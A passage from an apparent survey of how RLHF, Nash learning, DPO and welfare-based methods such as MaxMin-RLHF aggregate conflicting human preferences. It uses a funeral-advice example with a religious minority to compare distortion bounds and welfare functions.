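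The cyclic data that Huang and colleagues used to test their preference model don't show that people's overall preferences contain cycles either, because the researchers constructed the cycles. They took answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, then chose three answers where the first beat the second on one quality, the second beat the third on another, and the third beat the first on yet another. The test shows only that the model can learn a cycle.

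If most prompts have a Condorcet winner, as most elections do, then a Nash policy without a penalty gives a single answer to most prompts, and people who want a different answer never get it. If winners are rare, the policy mixes answers more often, but it can still give d only if d belongs to the Smith set.

### Would a different payoff help?

Nash learning uses the vote share as the payoff, but a developer could use a function of it instead. Shi and colleagues study games in which a policy receives Ψ(P(y over y′)) when its answer y meets the opponent's answer y′. They ask which functions Ψ keep the properties above, assuming that no two answers tie.

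The game is Condorcet consistent, meaning that it always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one, exactly when winning a vote pays at least as much as a tie and losing pays less. Smith consistency also requires wins and losses to balance. For functions that are continuous at one half, the exact conditions are

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

The vote share t and its log-odds, log[t/(1 − t)], satisfy both conditions. A payoff that depends only on who wins also gives Smith consistency, although it isn't continuous. d gets nothing under any of these payoffs.

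Shi and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness, since a preference model can misjudge the size of every majority and still lead to the right set of answers. But the model's predicted probabilities for y over y′ and y′ over y must sum to one, and several preference models in use don't guarantee that. The same robustness means that a developer can't help a 40% minority by changing the payoff for winning by a large or small margin.

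A more ambitious goal is preference matching, where the policy reproduces a target distribution exactly. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the target that Shi and colleagues take from earlier work by Xiao and colleagues is

π*(y) proportional to exp(r(y)).

With two answers, this gives each one its share of the vote, so a 51 to 49 split produces 51% and 49% of the output. Shi and colleagues prove that no game whose payoffs meet two conditions can make the target policy its only equilibrium for every target. The payoff must be the same constant whenever both policies give the same answer. When the answers differ, it must be a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, and this function can't depend on the target or on the number of answers.

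The conditions are there because comparing two answers gives a developer only the ratio of their target probabilities. The probabilities themselves depend on every other possible answer. If the developer knew the number of possible answers, n, a suitable payoff would be −π*(y′)/π*(y) for different answers and n − 1 for identical ones, but for a language model n is enormous and unknown.

The theorem applies to games without a KL penalty. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a game with the penalty matches the target when the payoffs are log-odds, the starting model is neutral and β = 1, for the same reason that reward training does with that starting model and β. But real starting models are far from neutral.

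Shi and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to extend the definition of the target to cases where people's votes form a cycle. In the funeral example, even a model that exactly matched the scores that best fit the votes would give a, b and c about 27% each and d 18%, although 40% of people rank d first.

### The case for maximal lotteries

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* defends this rule on grounds that don't depend on how it treats minorities. It argues that an aligned model should give the answer that a majority wants, shouldn't change its choice because of irrelevant alternatives, and should treat cycles in a principled way. On this view, majority rule requires excluding d, because the equilibrium beats it by 60 to 40. The equilibrium also beats a policy that gives each answer in proportion to its share of first choices, by 54 to 46, because that policy gives the majority its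 least favourite answer 40% of the time.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these properties by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour. They simulated a population in which three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red, then green, then blue. They used 2,048 simulated comparisons to train one copy of the model with a reward and another with SPO, the self-play method described earlier.

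The reward-trained copy almost always answered red, which has the highest Borda score, while the SPO copy almost always answered blue, the majority's first choice. Without green, both copies answered blue, so the presence of green, which nobody ranked first, had changed the reward-trained copy's answer. In a third test, the preferences of three equally large groups formed a cycle. The SPO copy gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas the reward-trained copy settled on green, although the votes did not favour it.

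Maximal lotteries also handle clones well. Under reward training, adding a reworded copy of plan a changed the probabilities of b and c. In a maximal lottery, a and its copy split a's one-third probability, and the probabilities of b and c stay the same.

Brandl and Brandt show that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies two such consistency requirements, given some mild technical conditions and an unlimited supply of possible alternatives:

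- Population-consistency: if two groups of voters would each accept the same lottery, the combined group accepts it too.
- Composition-consistency: adding variants of an alternative doesn't change the probabilities of the others, and the votes among the variants decide how they divide their own probability.

They also prove that no rule can be both population-consistent and unaffected by clones unless it uses probabilities to choose between alternatives. This is a serious argument for randomising, and for doing it this way. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a related result by the same two theorists, that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule to satisfy versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which rules out any fully satisfactory way to combine rankings into one.

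However, Kim and colleagues list the rule as violating monotonicity, the requirement that an alternative should never become less likely because someone ranks it higher. In the funeral example, suppose half of the religious people rank the secular plans a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. The vote shares stay the same. Now suppose half of the second group, 10% of the population, move a ahead of b. Plan a then beats b by 70 to 30 instead of 60 to 40, but its probability falls from 33% to 25%. Plan c rises to 50% because b, the plan that beats it, has become weaker.

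In the colour experiment, the reward-trained model picked red, a compromise that was everyone's first or second choice. The maximal lottery replaced it with blue, which was the majority's favourite but the last choice of two people in five. Someone who already accepts majority rule will see this as a correction, but the experiment gives no reason to accept majority rule.

The consistency requirements don't settle the matter either. Another rule, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and gives their favourite answer, so d would come up 40% of the time. According to Brandl and Brandt, this rule satisfies population-consistency and fails only composition-consistency. Under random dictatorship, clones of one answer don't take probability from the others, but only the people who rank a version of that answer first influence which version comes up. Composition-consistency would give everyone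 a say in that choice, including the religious people who want none of the secular plans. They might well give up their say over which secular plan comes up in return for getting d 40% of the time.

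## What can votes not show about how much an answer matters to someone?

Someone who slightly prefers one funeral plan to another casts the same vote as someone for whom the wrong plan would ruin the day. Reward training and Nash learning both start from such votes, so neither can deliberately give more weight to the person with more at stake. This matters most to minorities, because they are outvoted and the strength of their preference is often the best argument for giving them the answer they want anyway.

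### Two populations with the same votes

Suppose the people in the funeral example have utilities between 0 and 1. Each secular type values its first three choices at 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The other utilities could be those in table A or table B.

| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's value for d | 0.5 | 0 |
| Minority's value for d | 1 | 1 |
| Minority's value for a, b and c | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average utility if everyone gets a, b or c | 0.54 | 0.86 |
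| Average utility if everyone gets d | 0.70 | 0.40 |

In table A, the secular majority would find a religious ceremony acceptable, but the religious minority gets nothing from a secular one. In table B, the minority would be nearly as happy with a secular ceremony, but the majority gets nothing from a religious one. Each secular plan is the first choice of one type in the majority, the second choice of another and the third choice of another, so the majority values it at 0.9 on average. In table A, a secular plan has an average utility of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, while the religious plan, d, has 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70.

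If people always vote for what they prefer, both tables produce the same votes, so a method that uses only votes must choose the same policy for both. The Nash policy without a penalty never gives d. Never giving d is the best choice in table B but loses 0.16 in table A. Giving d half the time would lose 0.08 in table A and 0.23 in table B.

*Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) describes three voters who choose between a new option and the status quo. The new option is almost always worth either 10 or −100 to each of the first two voters, and either 1 or −1 to the third, with both values equally likely in each case. The best rule that only counts votes requires all three to agree, because a single "no" has almost a two-thirds chance of coming from someone who would lose 100. This rule gains the three voters a combined 2.6 or so on average, while a rule based on everyone's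 stakes would ignore the third voter and gain 5.

### What noisy votes reveal

People sometimes vote against their own preference, and they presumably do so more often when they care little. This makes votes more informative about intensity. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities u. The probability that a person chooses y over y′ is then

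σ(s · [u(y) − u(y′)]),

where s measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. (Gölz and colleagues write β for s, which has nothing to do with the KL weight.) With s = 5, a person chooses an answer worth 0.2 more to them 73% of the time, and an answer worth a full point more 99% of the time.

The next table shows d's share of the votes against any one secular plan.

| | Table A | Table B |
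|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 53% | 39% |
| s = 5 | 47% | 30% |
| No mistakes | 40% | 40% |

With s = 1, the majority vote favours the answer with the higher average utility in both tables. With s = 5, d loses in table A despite its higher average utility, because the logistic curve flattens at large utility differences. The minority prefers d by 1 point and votes for it 99% of the time, while the majority prefers a secular plan by only 0.4 on average but votes for it 87% of the time.

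Halpern and colleagues explain that the answer with the highest average utility can't be reliably identified from votes unless the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with the difference in utility. Suppose that 20% of people value d at 1 and a at 0, while 80% value a at 0.1 and d at 0. With s = 5, the votes split 50–50, although d's average utility is 0.20 and a's is 0.08. If a and d trade places, a has the higher average utility but the votes still split 50–50, so the two populations can't be distinguished even with unlimited votes.

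### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the potential loss by *distortion*, a concept from voting theory. For a given method, it is the largest possible value, over all populations, of

average utility of the best policy / average utility of the method's policy,

when the method has as many votes as it wants. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always achieves the highest possible average.

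The 50–50 example leads to a lower limit for every method. Suppose there are a thousand answers, and the 80% value all of them except d at 0.1. Every vote is still 50–50, so a method can only guess which answer is the special one. It will usually achieve an average utility of about 0.08 instead of 0.20, a ratio of 2.5. If the majority's utilities shrink towards zero, and the minority shrinks enough to keep the votes even, the ratio approaches

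D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

When each person provides one comparison and the number of answers is large, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than D(s), which is 1.08 for s = 1, 2.53 for s = 5 and 5.0 for s = 10. D(s) grows without limit as people become more reliable, so votes from people who never make mistakes guarantee no upper bound on distortion.

Even when each person makes several comparisons, the limit still applies to any method that gives little probability to a Condorcet loser, an answer that loses to every other answer. Voting theorists usually want a rule to avoid such answers, but in the funeral example the Condorcet loser, d, has the highest average utility in table A.

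Nash learning matches the lower limit exactly. The proof starts from the fact that its policy gets at least half the votes against any rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(s(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (s/4) · u − (σ(s) − 1/2) · v.

Let u be a person's utility from the Nash policy's answer and v their utility from the best policy's answer. The left side, averaged over people and answers, is the Nash policy's vote share minus a half, which can't be negative. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most D(s) = (s/4)/(σ(s) − 1/2) times the Nash policy's.

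Reward training has weaker guarantees, and DPO shares them in this analysis.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D(s) | At least D(s) |
| Nash learning | D(s) | D(s) |
| Reward training | At least about s for large s, at most D(s)² | Can grow exponentially with s, or have no bound |

The right-hand column uses a limit on KL distance from the starting model instead of a penalty. Gölz and colleagues prove that the two versions are equivalent and compare each method with the best policy within the same limit.

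The paper's example of exponential distortion has three answers, x, y and z. With s = 5, 97.5% of people value z at 1, x at 0.2 and y at 0, while the other 2.5% value y at 1 and both x and z at 0. If nearly all the comparisons are against z, y gets a higher reward than x because y wins 3.1% of its votes against z and x wins 3.0%. Suppose the starting model almost never gives z, and the KL limit prevents training from changing that. Training then favours y over x, although x has an average utility of 0.195 and y only 0.025. This gives a tiny minority its preferred answer and leaves the majority worse off, so low distortion and protection for minorities are different goals.

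This example relies on comparisons that differ greatly from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward training can do when the comparisons come from the starting model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study this mismatch and analyse training with clipped rewards. They describe RLHF in their subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

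A KL limit doesn't change the guarantee for Nash learning, but it lowers the standard of comparison. Suppose the starting model gives d 1% of the time and the policy may move up to a KL distance of 0.5 from it. The best permitted policy for table A gives d 22% of the time and has an average utility of about 0.58. A policy that never gives d has a ratio of 1.07 against this policy, compared with 1.30 without the limit.

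### Average utility and the worst-off group

The guarantee of D(s) covers the average person in the worst case, and a policy can meet it while giving a large group nothing. With s = 5 in table A, d still loses every comparison, so the Nash policy gives only secular plans. Its ratio is 0.70/0.54, or 1.30, well below the limit of 2.53, but the religious 40% get a utility of zero.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups, possibly overlapping, that the developer names in advance. The method keeps a separate policy for each group, and each person's single comparison updates the policies of all that person's groups. A user then gets a mixture of their groups' policies. With enough data, each group's average utility is within a factor of D(s) of what the best single policy for that group would achieve. If nearly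 everyone in a group shares a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the factor approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. They grouped people by age, gender, coffee expertise, whether they had children and whether they worked from home, and included the whole population as a sixth group. The table gives the average ratio for the worst-off group in each run.

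| Policy | Worst group's ratio |
|---|---|
| Separate policies for groups | 1.08 |
| All coffees equally often, no training | 1.12 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-off group would have been better off without any training. The researchers chose the groups after looking at part of the data, which may have favoured their method. Their method also requires information about which groups each user belongs to, and it gives different users different answers. If group membership gives no information about preferences, the worst-case factor is no better than before.

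### What richer questions recover

When people must choose between two answers, their votes don't show whether they are indifferent, as the religious minority is between a and b. With a "no preference" button, the 60 to 40 vote would become 40% for a, 20% for b and 40% with no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when a split vote reflects lasting differences between people and when it reflects indifference hidden by the forced choice.

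Asking each person a second question shows which preferences go together. In the funeral example, 40% of people choose d over a and d over b. In the population where everyone is alike and undecided, only 16% would choose d both times.

A developer needs to know how much an answer matters to each person to take inequality into account. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a welfare function that penalizes inequality ranks the first answer higher.

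*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) gives more exact results for people whose utilities are weighted sums of an answer's known features:

- One comparison per person is enough to estimate the average person's weights and choose an answer with nearly the highest average utility.
- It isn't enough to learn how much the weights vary between people, so it can't support rules that depend on inequality.
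- Two comparisons per person, or one suitably designed graded comparison, identify the full distribution of weights, although estimating it accurately takes much more data.

Other researchers recommend asking about three answers at once. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for these "ternary preferences" when the developer doesn't know which annotators belong to which group. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices can't identify correlations between people's preferences, whereas picking the best of three can. In the funeral example, 40% of people would choose d from among a, b and d, because a and b compete for the same secular voters, but scores fitted to the pairwise votes predict only 25%.

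These questions would reveal the religious minority, but they still wouldn't distinguish table A from table B if people never make mistakes. Each person ranks the four answers in the same order in both tables, so they would respond the same way to any question about that order.

Gambles show how much an answer matters better than votes do, at least for the majority. Suppose someone who ranks the plans a, b, c, d can have c for certain or take a 70% chance of a and a 30% chance of d. In table A, the gamble is worth 0.85 to them and c is worth 0.8, so they should take the gamble. In table B, the gamble is worth only 0.7, so they should choose c. Few annotators would enjoy answering hundreds of such questions, but trade-offs between features can also show how much something matters. A religious user who prefers a badly written religious answer to a well-written secular one shows that the religious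 content matters more to them than the writing.

Halpern and colleagues also mention response times as a sign of how strongly someone prefers an answer. Developers could record these without asking any extra questions. A quick choice may reflect a strong preference, but it may equally reflect a short text or a careless annotator, so developers would need to adjust for text length and carelessness.

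### What direct alignment can learn

Methods such as DPO skip the separate reward model, which makes it harder to correct for differences between people. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider a population with several types, each with its own rewards, and look for the policy that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty. They prove that, under any continuous model of how people choose, no method can use anonymous votes to learn even how answers rank by average reward.

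Their example concerns summaries. Three equally common types give short, medium and long summaries these rewards:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

DPO favours the medium summary because it gets slightly more than half the votes against each of the others, even though it has the lowest average reward. DPO gives too little weight to the strong preferences of types 1 and 2.

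Let Δ be the difference in a person's reward between two answers, and Δ̄ its average over people. DPO in effect assumes that the vote share is σ(Δ̄), when it is really the average of σ(Δ). Shirali and colleagues add a correction for the variance between people:

average of σ(Δ) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ),

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. Estimating the variance requires pairs of labels from the same person, but the developer doesn't have to know anything else about that person. In a small simulation, the correction moved DPO's policy away from middling answers and towards those with the highest average reward.

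If someone from every type labels every comparison, unanimous votes are enough to calculate the sum of the types' reward differences exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that everyone chooses y rather than everyone choosing y′ are exp(sum of Δ), where Δ is each type's reward difference between y and y′. In table A with s = 5, a five-person panel with one person from each secular type and two from the religious minority chooses d over a in 98% of its unanimous votes, even though d gets only 47% of the individual votes. But only about one such panel in 600 is unanimous.

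Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods of this kind cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any loss function that leads to the right policy has to ignore all comparisons on which the types disagree. These comparisons are usually most of the data, and they are what the developer wanted to learn from.

The researchers tested the exact method by training Llama-3-8B on chatbot answers, using votes from three artificial annotator types who preferred long, short and medium-length answers. The trained model agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. A separate reward model improved from 89.6% to 93.9%. The exact method required redrawing the three types' votes on each pair until they all agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators. The researchers suggest a more practical alternative, which is to train a reward model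 for each type, average the rewards and use the result to relabel the data for DPO. This also uses the disagreements, but the developer has to train and store several models and know each annotator's type.

### Can utilities be compared between people?

Averaging utilities makes sense only if a utility of 0.5 means the same for everyone. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish this. In the funeral example, choices between gambles can distinguish the majority's utilities in the two tables, but not the minority's. The minority has one favourite and three equally good alternatives in both tables, so widening the gap between them from 0.2 to 1 changes none of its choices. Adding a fifth option, such as no help at all, would distinguish the two cases, but only if the developer assumes that getting no help is equally bad for everyone.

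The Bradley–Terry analyses handle this problem by assuming that s is the same for everybody. Under that assumption, a person who chooses consistently appears to care more than one who chooses erratically. The inconsistent raters whom Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out might then seem to have little at stake, when they may just have been tired or confused by the question.

Averaging utilities at least requires less comparison between groups than some alternatives. Adding the same amount to all of one group's utilities changes neither its votes nor which policy has the highest average, but it can change which group is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid such ambiguity, so votes alone are not enough to maximise the smallest utility or the product of utilities.

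One reply to Robbins is to build a common scale from each person's own preferences. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) derives a measure of social welfare that depends only on individuals' preferences, including those over gambles. A simpler approach sets everyone's best answer to 1 and their worst to 0. In table A, this lowers d's average from 0.70 to 0.40 and each secular plan's average from 0.54 to 0.48, so the secular plans now win. The rescaled scores no longer reflect that the majority could live with d, which was the main reason to choose it.

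A better reply is that rough comparisons are often enough. In table A, d has the higher total as long as one point of utility for a religious person counts for more than 0.6 points for a secular person. In table B, d has the higher total only if that point counts for more than 6.75. Someone who doubts that utilities are exactly comparable could still accept that d has the higher total in table A but not in table B.

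Counting votes without comparing utilities isn't neutral either, because it gives every preference the same weight. In table A, it treats the majority's average loss of 0.4 from getting d as equal to the minority's loss of 1 from not getting it.

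## How can the interests of several groups be combined in one policy?

A developer who is willing to compare utilities between people still has to decide how to weigh one group's interests against another's. In the funeral example, each additional religious answer helps the religious minority and makes the secular majority worse off. The developer can use better data to measure the gain and the loss, but needs a welfare function to decide which should count for more, and the usual welfare functions lead to very different policies.

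### Three welfare functions

Write U for a group's average utility under a policy and w for the group's share of the population. Most of this literature uses one of three welfare functions:

- The average adds up w · U over all groups.
- The Nash product multiplies together U^w for all groups.
- Max-min takes the smallest U and ignores the rest.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, treat these as members of one family. For M groups with equal weight, it is

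W = [(U₁^α + … + U_M^α)/M]^(1/α).

Setting α = 1 gives the average. The formula approaches the Nash product as α goes to 0, and max-min as α goes to minus infinity. A lower α gives more priority to groups that are badly off.

The case for maximizing average utility is that it counts a gain equally whoever receives it. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that someone with an equal chance of being any member of a society would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. Critics reply that a large gain to one person doesn't make up for another person's loss, because they are different people.

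Max-min is one way to take that reply seriously. Its best-known defender is the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in 1971 that social inequalities are unjust unless they benefit the worst-off. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions and about goods such as income and opportunity, so his argument supports max-min for a chatbot's answers only by analogy.

Max-min also can't choose between policies if a third group gets nothing from any funeral advice, because the smallest utility is then zero under every policy. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off groups, then the third-worst-off if those are tied too, and so on. In this example, leximin chooses the policy that max-min would have chosen for the other two groups alone.

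The Nash product lies between the average and max-min. A small change increases the product if the groups' percentage gains in utility exceed their percentage losses, with each group weighted by its share. Raising a group's utility from 0.2 to 0.3 is a 50% gain, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 is a 12.5% gain. The product is zero if any group's utility is zero, so maximizing it leaves a group with zero utility only when every policy would leave some group with zero utility.

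### What each rule does with the two utility tables

The majority values d at 0.5 in table A of the previous section but gets nothing from it in table B. The minority gets nothing from a secular plan in table A but values one at 0.8 in table B.

Let p be the probability that the policy gives d, with the rest spread evenly over a, b and c, and leave out the KL penalty. In table A, the religious minority then has a utility of p. The secular majority has 0.9(1 − p) + 0.5p, or 0.9 − 0.4p. The logarithm of the Nash product is

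0.6 · log(0.9 − 0.4p) + 0.4 · log p.

It is highest where its slope is zero, which means

0.4/p = 0.24/(0.9 − 0.4p).

Multiplying out gives 0.36 − 0.16p = 0.24p, so p = 0.9. The best max-min policy makes the two utilities equal, so 0.9 − 0.4p = p, which gives p = 0.64. The average is 0.54 + 0.16p, which is highest at p = 1. The same steps give the results for table B.

| | Average | Nash product | Max-min |
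|---|---|---|---|
| Table A: chance of d | 100% | 90% | 64% |
| Majority's and minority's utility | 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.54 and 0.90 | 0.64 and 0.64 |
| Table B: chance of d | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Majority's and minority's utility | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.82 and 0.82 |

In table A, all three rules give d most of the time, while Nash learning without a penalty never gives it. Max-min benefits the minority least here, although it has the strongest reputation for protecting minorities. If everyone gets d, the secular majority is the worst-off group, so max-min moves the policy back towards secular plans. In table B, max-min takes 0.08 from each secular person to give each religious person 0.02.

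These utilities are averages over many answers. In table A, a religious person's average is 0.64, but each answer gives her either d or a secular plan that is worth nothing to her. All three rules, when applied to averages, treat this the same as a utility of 0.64 from every answer.

### When a small group decides

Max-min doesn't use group shares. The next table keeps the utilities of table A and varies the religious group's share of the population.

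| Religious share | Average | Nash product | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 2% | 64% |
| 10% | 0% | 23% | 64% |
| 25% | 0% | 56% | 64% |
| 40% | 100% | 90% | 64% |

When the religious group is 1% of the population, max-min lowers the average utility from 0.89 to 0.64. Out of 100 people, 99 each lose about 0.26 and one gains 0.64. Maximizing the average means never choosing d while the group's share is below 29% and always choosing it above that, much as a majority vote switches at 50%. Under the Nash product, the chance of d rises gradually, at 2.25 times the group's share, until the chance reaches 100%.

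Under max-min, a group that is hard to please can control the whole policy even if it gains little, because it is always the worst off. Suppose the minority valued d at 0.1 and the secular plans at 0. Max-min would then select d every time, lowering the majority's value from 0.9 to 0.5 to raise the minority's from 0 to 0.1.

Some developers may want a blend of max-min and the average. In table A with a 1% minority, maximizing a weighted sum of the two never gives d until the weight on the worst-off group passes 28%, and then gives it 64% of the time. The Nash product is a better choice for developers who want a gradual compromise.

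### Bargaining, fallbacks and scales

The Nash product comes from a 1950 paper in which John Nash asked how two parties would divide the gains from an agreement. If they fail to agree, each gets a fallback utility f. Nash proved that four conditions single out the agreement that maximises the product of the gains, (U₁ − f₁)(U₂ − f₂):

- No other agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other.
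- Parties in identical positions get the same.
- Changing the scale or the zero point of one party's utilities doesn't change the agreement.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change it either.

Weighting by group share, as in the tables above, gives up the condition about identical positions.

The calculation for table A set both fallbacks to zero, as if the alternative were no advice at all. With other fallbacks, the chance of d becomes

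p = 0.9 − f(secular) + 0.6 · f(religious),

as long as both groups gain. If secular people could easily find advice elsewhere and had a fallback of 0.3, d would drop from 90% to 60%. If the fallback is a starting model that gives all four answers equally often, there is nothing to negotiate. Any change from 25% hurts one of the groups, so the policy stays there.

In a negotiation, a party with good alternatives can hold out for more, but a developer who chooses on people's behalf has less reason to favour the group that needs the chatbot less.

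Methods that learn utilities from votes have to pick a fallback, even if only implicitly. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every reward to keep all the utilities positive, and they acknowledge that this constant can change which policy wins. No number of votes can determine the constant, because it cancels out of every comparison. In table A, adding 0.25 to everyone's utilities raises d from 90% to 100% under the Nash product. With a very large constant, the Nash product gives the same policy as the average.

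In return, the Nash product doesn't depend on how a developer scales one group's utilities relative to another's. If the religious group's utilities in table A were all half as large, the average would switch from always giving d to never giving it, and max-min would go from giving d 64% of the time to always giving it. The Nash product would still give d 90% of the time. Someone who shares Robbins's doubts about comparing utilities therefore has a reason to prefer the Nash product, if there is an obvious fallback.

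### Training for the worst-off group

During training, each of these rules amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. Under the average, the weights are fixed at the group shares. Under the Nash product, a group's weight is its share divided by its utility (w/U), so the weight rises as the utility falls. Under max-min, the group currently worst off has all the weight.

The average is the easiest to train because a fixed weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, which standard reinforcement learning can maximise. The other rules need weights that change with the policy, which can require solving the training problem repeatedly. According to Zhong and colleagues, *Projection Optimization* (2025), by Xiong and Singh, reduces this computation for nonlinear rules that combine several groups or objectives. Cai and colleagues call the method MOP.

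MaxMin-RLHF is the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose after their theorem on the alignment gap. It first has to find the groups, using a standard statistical procedure called expectation-maximisation:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each group that the developer expects.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together.
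3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat the assignment and the retraining until the groups stop changing.

The second stage trains the policy. In each round, the algorithm calculates the policy's average reward under every group's reward model and picks the group whose average is lowest. It then takes one step of ordinary reinforcement learning on that group's reward, with a KL penalty. If another group then has the lowest average, the next round uses that group's reward instead.

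Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on the pairs of simulated groups described earlier. The table gives win rates against the original Tulu2-7B on the same 50 prompts. In each cell, the first figure is the win rate judged by the standard of the group that was the majority in the unbalanced data, and the second is the win rate judged by the other group's standard.

| Groups divided over | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
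|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| Length | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| Friendliness | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF raises the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with the single reward trained on 10:1 data. But the users in MaxMin-RLHF's training data appear to have come equally from both groups, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. In that column, the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points, and the first group gains 1 or 2. All six differences favour MaxMin-RLHF, which is encouraging, but 50 prompts are too few to show how large the benefit is.

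One model does better by both standards, which is also odd because one group wants answers for schoolchildren and the other wants answers for PhD students. Perhaps training improved qualities that both simulated groups liked. GPT-4 was both annotator and judge, so the win rates provide little evidence about real people.

A deeper problem is that MaxMin-RLHF compares average rewards from separately trained models, although votes don't determine the zero point of a group's rewards. If one model happens to score every answer three points lower than the other, its group may count as the worst off in every round, and the policy then serves only that group. A developer could instead compare each group's gain over the starting model, or its shortfall from the best policy for that group. These are different ethical choices. In table A, max-min gives d 25% of the time if it equalises gains over a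 neutral starting model, 64% if it equalises utilities, and 71% if it equalises shortfalls.

### Learning what a small group wants

A method that serves the worst-off group needs an accurate model of that group's preferences. In MaxMin-RLHF, each reward model learns only from its own group's comparisons, which may be few. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the experiment on short and positive film reviews with different group sizes. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's scores fell as its share of the data fell, and they approached the majority's only once that share reached about 20%.

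Their remedy relies on tastes that the groups have in common. The reward for group g is

r_g(y) = φ(y) · B w_g,

where φ(y) is a list of features of the answer. The matrix B condenses these features into a few traits, such as brevity or correctness, and w_g here is the list of weights that group g puts on the traits. Everyone's comparisons help to train B, so the small group's data only have to determine its weights. The policy training still follows max-min.

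Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound that is inversely proportional to the square root of the total number of comparisons. The corresponding bound for MaxMin-RLHF depends in the same way on the number made by the group itself. If a minority group made 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the first bound would be a tenfold improvement. But that bound is too optimistic for very small groups, because nobody can work out a group's weights from a single comparison, however much data the other groups have contributed. The bound that Zhong and colleagues derive for a similar model keeps a term that depends on each group's own data, and under it sharing data brings a large benefit only when there are many groups.

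Each experiment used two groups, a majority and a minority. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short texts, and the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. In the maths task, the majority's score was 80% brevity and 20% correctness, and the minority's score replaced brevity with detailed, step-by-step explanation. The table gives the minority's average score under each method.

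| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A max-min policy trained on the true scores reached 0.81 on the reviews and about 0.41 on the maths problems. SharedRep-RLHF closes part of the gap to these results for small minorities, but MaxMin-RLHF does better on the maths problems when the minority has 15% or 20% of the data. A shared layer can also obscure what is distinctive about a group, and this loss may outweigh the benefit of sharing once the group has enough data of its own.

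The amount of data doesn't easily explain some of the maths results. MaxMin-RLHF did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% one, and SharedRep-RLHF did slightly worse at 20% than at 1%. Differences between training runs may be the cause. The researchers also built a shared taste into both tasks and told the algorithms who belonged to which group, so the tests suit SharedRep-RLHF well.

### Putting more weight on badly served groups

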